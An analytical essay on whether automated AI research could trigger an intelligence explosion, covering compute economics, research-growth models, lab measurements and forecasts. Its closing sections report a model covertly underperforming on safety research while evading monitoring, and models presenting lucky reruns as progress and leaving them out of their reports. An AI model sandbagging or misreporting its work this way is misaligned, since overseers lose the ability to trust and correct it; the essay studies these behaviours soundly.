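Research uses chips that could be serving customers. If an hour of a chip's work would sell for $5, using that hour for research costs the developer $5 in lost revenue, even if the chip costs only $2 an hour to run. Research is therefore expensive when customers want more computing than the developer can supply. If sales fall short of expectations, as OpenAI's have recently, chips become available for research, but the company may soon struggle to pay for them.

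Copying also reduces the reward. Suppose a discovery costs $2 billion and brings in an extra $500 million a month until rivals catch up. It earns $4 billion if they take eight months, but only $1.5 billion, less than it cost, if they take three. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that American progress helps Chinese companies in this way too. The risk of being copied gives developers a reason to guard their methods and keep their best research systems private. It is a weaker reason to stop, because a company that stopped would lose whatever lead it had.

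Investors who want profit might object to the research budget, since cutting it would be the quickest way to raise this year's earnings. So far, revenue growth has kept them patient. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $40 billion in August 2026, triple the $13 billion of a year earlier. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. In August, Anthropic told investors to expect a profitable third quarter, according to a Financial Times story that Willison (2026) quotes. It made an operating loss instead, but investors still wanted its shares in November.

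The most serious commercial objection is that current products may already be good enough. The same Financial Times story reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. If customers won't pay more for a more capable model, a developer has less reason to build one.

But cheap models also come from research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, notes that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04. A developer whose customers want low prices therefore has good reason to automate its research, and the efficiency gains that lower its prices also let it run more AI researchers on each chip. A developer trying only to undercut a competitor could therefore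 help bring about an intelligence explosion.

These pressures change how much compute goes into research, but none gives a developer a reason to hand the work back to people, though a government could provide one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that each company uses to make models more capable, with auditors checking how the company divides its compute. In their illustration, that share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Companies might resist this less than a ban, since they could sell the compute they diverted from research. Inspectors could also measure compute, which Anthropic calls "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted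 by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

No such limit exists, and Anthropic's own policy hasn't stopped the research either. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI helped much, and automation is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

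### When would the research accelerate?

Economists have a standard model of research that improves the researchers. Let A be the capability of AI systems, measured by how much research they can do with a given amount of compute. If AI does all the research, total research effort grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, but it is also inversely proportional to A^β, because ideas become harder to find as A rises. It is therefore proportional to A^λ/A^β, or A^(λ − β).

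λ is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and lower if the extra researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same equipment. If β is 1, each doubling of capability doubles the effort needed for the next 1 per cent improvement. Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1, and slows if it is less than 1.

With β = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is set at one year. Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger.

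| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 122 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 3.6 | 0.16 | 1.2 years |

So an r slightly above 1 would produce acceleration, but not a sudden leap. An r of 3.6 would produce a leap that is hard to believe, because the fifth doubling would take less than seven hours, much less time than a large training run. Something the formula leaves out, such as the time experiments take, would slow progress before then.

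The formula applies only once AI does all the research. While AI is still taking over tasks from people, total effort can grow faster than AI's capability, so research may speed up for a time even if r is below 1. Faster progress at a developer today is therefore weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating after automation is complete.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought gave a central estimate of about 1.2 for AI software as a whole, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Across that range, ten doublings could take anywhere from just over a year to more than a century, as the table shows.

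### Would a fixed supply of chips stop it?

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automated researchers could cause an intelligence explosion without more hardware. Developers have historically bought more chips while hiring more researchers, so estimates of r may attribute discoveries to the extra researchers when those discoveries also depended on extra experiments. A million automated researchers sharing the chips that a thousand human researchers use now would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

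*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips available for research. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling only labour raises it by 46 per cent. Suppose r is 1.2 when labour and compute grow together. If compute stops growing, r falls to 55 per cent of that, or 0.66, and progress slows because r is below 1. For progress to accelerate on a fixed set of chips, r would have to be above 1.82 when both inputs grow together.

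People who expect an explosion reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method gives the same result with half the chips, a developer can run twice as many experiments on the chips it already has. More capable researchers would also waste fewer experiments. Both effects make the penalty smaller than 45 per cent, but they are weaker for methods that work only in very large models, because a developer has to test those at nearly full size.

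The historical data are inconclusive. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute at four AI developers. The two looked like good substitutes when they counted all research compute, but labour could hardly replace compute when they instead counted how many experiments a developer could run at the scale of its largest models.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for growth in the supply of chips. They estimate that the compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about 10-fold a year. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. If AI and human researchers each contributed 100 units of effort this year, AI would contribute 2,500 next year and humans about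 104, so the total would rise 13-fold.

Much of this growth depends on hardware. The tenfold fall in cost comes partly from training with 4.5 times as much compute each year. Better algorithms provide only a threefold gain, plus whatever post-training adds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as the supply of power. At 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years. A run with 10,000 times the compute of one that costs $300 million would cost $3 trillion at the same prices.

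If compute is the bottleneck, an intelligence explosion needs investors as well as ideas. They would have to keep funding chip purchases on a scale that makes sense only if they expect AI to transform the economy. If r is high enough for software progress alone to sustain an explosion, developers could continue with the chips they already own, even after investors lost interest.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

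The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded how much of it was automated.

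At the "AI leads" level, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Less than 1 per cent of the work was at this level or above in February. By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of it entirely alone.

Having one copy of Claude grade the work of other copies is an obvious weakness, although it should matter less in measuring the change since February if the grading stayed the same. The figure also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26 per cent used to take a quarter of everyone's time and now took none, research would be only about a third faster.

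METR, the non-profit that Anthropic admitted as an evaluator, tried to measure the speed directly. Its team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR used an index that combines Anthropic's results on many tests. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

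Other reasonable ways of judging how hard the test questions are give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other developers. Most of the tests have clear answers, so they may reveal little about messier work. METR also guessed, and described it as a guess, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses another of its conclusions, that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.)

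Tadepalli disputes the 80 per cent. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training runs as the explanation, but researchers also need compute for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more of it, since otherwise they would run out of chips to test their ideas on. Once Tadepalli counts this extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. In a sense AI still caused the rest by making the chips worth buying, but Anthropic had to decide to buy them, and a regulator or lender could have prevented the purchase.

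### Can AI come up with the ideas?

Anthropic has some evidence that AI can do AI research. In an experiment published in April 2026, the company asked a team of Claude agents to work out how a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant that the strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as when it was trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't work as well on full-sized models.

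In another test, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A Claude judge, given the investigation's outcome, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

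Outside tests have been less encouraging. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new post-training method. Epoch compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

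On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for this, and Sol seemed to have copied the method from earlier work. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which raises the best score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its final report. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its report.

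Epoch also tested two newer models, which struggled to implement SDPO even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several experiments went badly.

Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that people had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, which the original researchers reviewed and rejected. Those reviewers may have been too harsh on papers that competed with their own work. To guard against bias, Kirgis and colleagues recorded their own predictions before the agents started, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement*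 (2026). They saw the same failures with a second model that had different software around it.

One method and two questions are a small sample, and newer models have appeared since. Anthropic also argues that original ideas matter less than people think. It says that breakthroughs in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well.

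That would explain how AI could nearly double the speed of Anthropic's research while failing Epoch's test. People still supply most of the ideas, and AI tests them much faster. But research done this way can speed up only until people can't keep up. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have more ideas and tools than they can pursue. A full intelligence explosion requires AI to also take over choosing which ideas to pursue.

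Outsiders may find it increasingly hard to tell whether this has happened. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within a week of METR's assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

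The forecast starts from METR's two main numbers. If Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes research about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). By Tadepalli's formula, researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have to become 2.6 times as productive to achieve that speedup.

Lifland and colleagues then extend several trends, including the share of Anthropic's work that AI has taken over, which they estimate points to late 2027. A cruder calculation shows why such trends give early dates. Claude led at most about 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent by August, so the odds that it led a given piece of work rose about 35-fold, from 1:99 to about 1:3. Another 35-fold rise in the odds would bring the share to 92 per cent by February 2027. But the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first,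 and leading a task under supervision is not the same as doing it alone.

Employees' reports of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028. In the group's own detailed model, the median is February 2027 among versions that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and somewhat later among those that also show a smaller speed-up in May.

These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of them rely on data from one company, and the METR report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 per cent. This may mean either that AI is advancing faster than the group expected or that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues favour the first explanation, though they say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

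Ege Erdil saw the same evidence but remains much more cautious. In a debate on 27 November, published as Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Although his forecast allows an extra year, his probability is well below the AI Futures Project's lowest figure. Much of the disagreement is probably about compute. Someone who thinks researchers can't achieve much without more experiments will expect automation to speed up progress until it runs short of chips.

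Neither forecast depends on companies losing interest. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that developers will go ahead as soon as they can unless there is a deliberate slowdown, which the project's members want.

### Would AI systems want to build successors?

Once AI systems do the research, their own inclinations could matter as much as their developers'. Chalmers acknowledged that such systems might decline to build successors, and Salib thinks they would have good reason to. Anthropic also suggests that future models that can't solve the alignment problem might be "sufficiently wise to halt development".

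In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* provided the first good evidence that a model's inclinations can affect AI research. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and varied only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when told the work was capabilities research, but only about 10 per cent when told it was safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

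Astra did worse on tasks it had ethical doubts about, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Instead, the model did poor work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. The performance gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find out exactly why.

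This shows that a model can do less than its best at research without its developer noticing at first, but not that models object to being replaced. Astra worked harder on making AI more capable than on making it safe, so if this tendency affected the race to superintelligence at all, it probably reduced safety more than speed.

Even a real reluctance to build successors might only delay an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems held back on all research as much as Astra did on safety, and so contributed 10 units of effort instead of 16. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, research would go at about 57 per cent of its normal speed, and a doubling that would otherwise take a year would take 21 months. But r would still be 1.2, so each doubling would still take 0.87 times as long as the one before. To prevent an explosion, the systems would have to become more reluctant as they became more capable.

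They might do so if Salib is right that more intelligent systems will see the danger more clearly. Developers have strong reasons to prevent it, though. They choose which model does their research, and they will prefer one that makes faster progress. If Anthropic's model held back, OpenAI's might not. Training also tends to remove reluctance that lowers a model's score on tasks with clear answers, such as making code run faster. A model could hide its reluctance more easily in open-ended research, where its developer can't tell whether the model held back or the problem was hard.

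The behaviour Epoch saw may be a more immediate obstacle. Fable 5 and Sol showed no sign of opposing the research, but they presented lucky results as real progress. As long as AI systems do this, people have to check their work, and research can go no faster than the checking. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make their models honest about research, and if they succeed, they will remove one of the things that now slow automated research.
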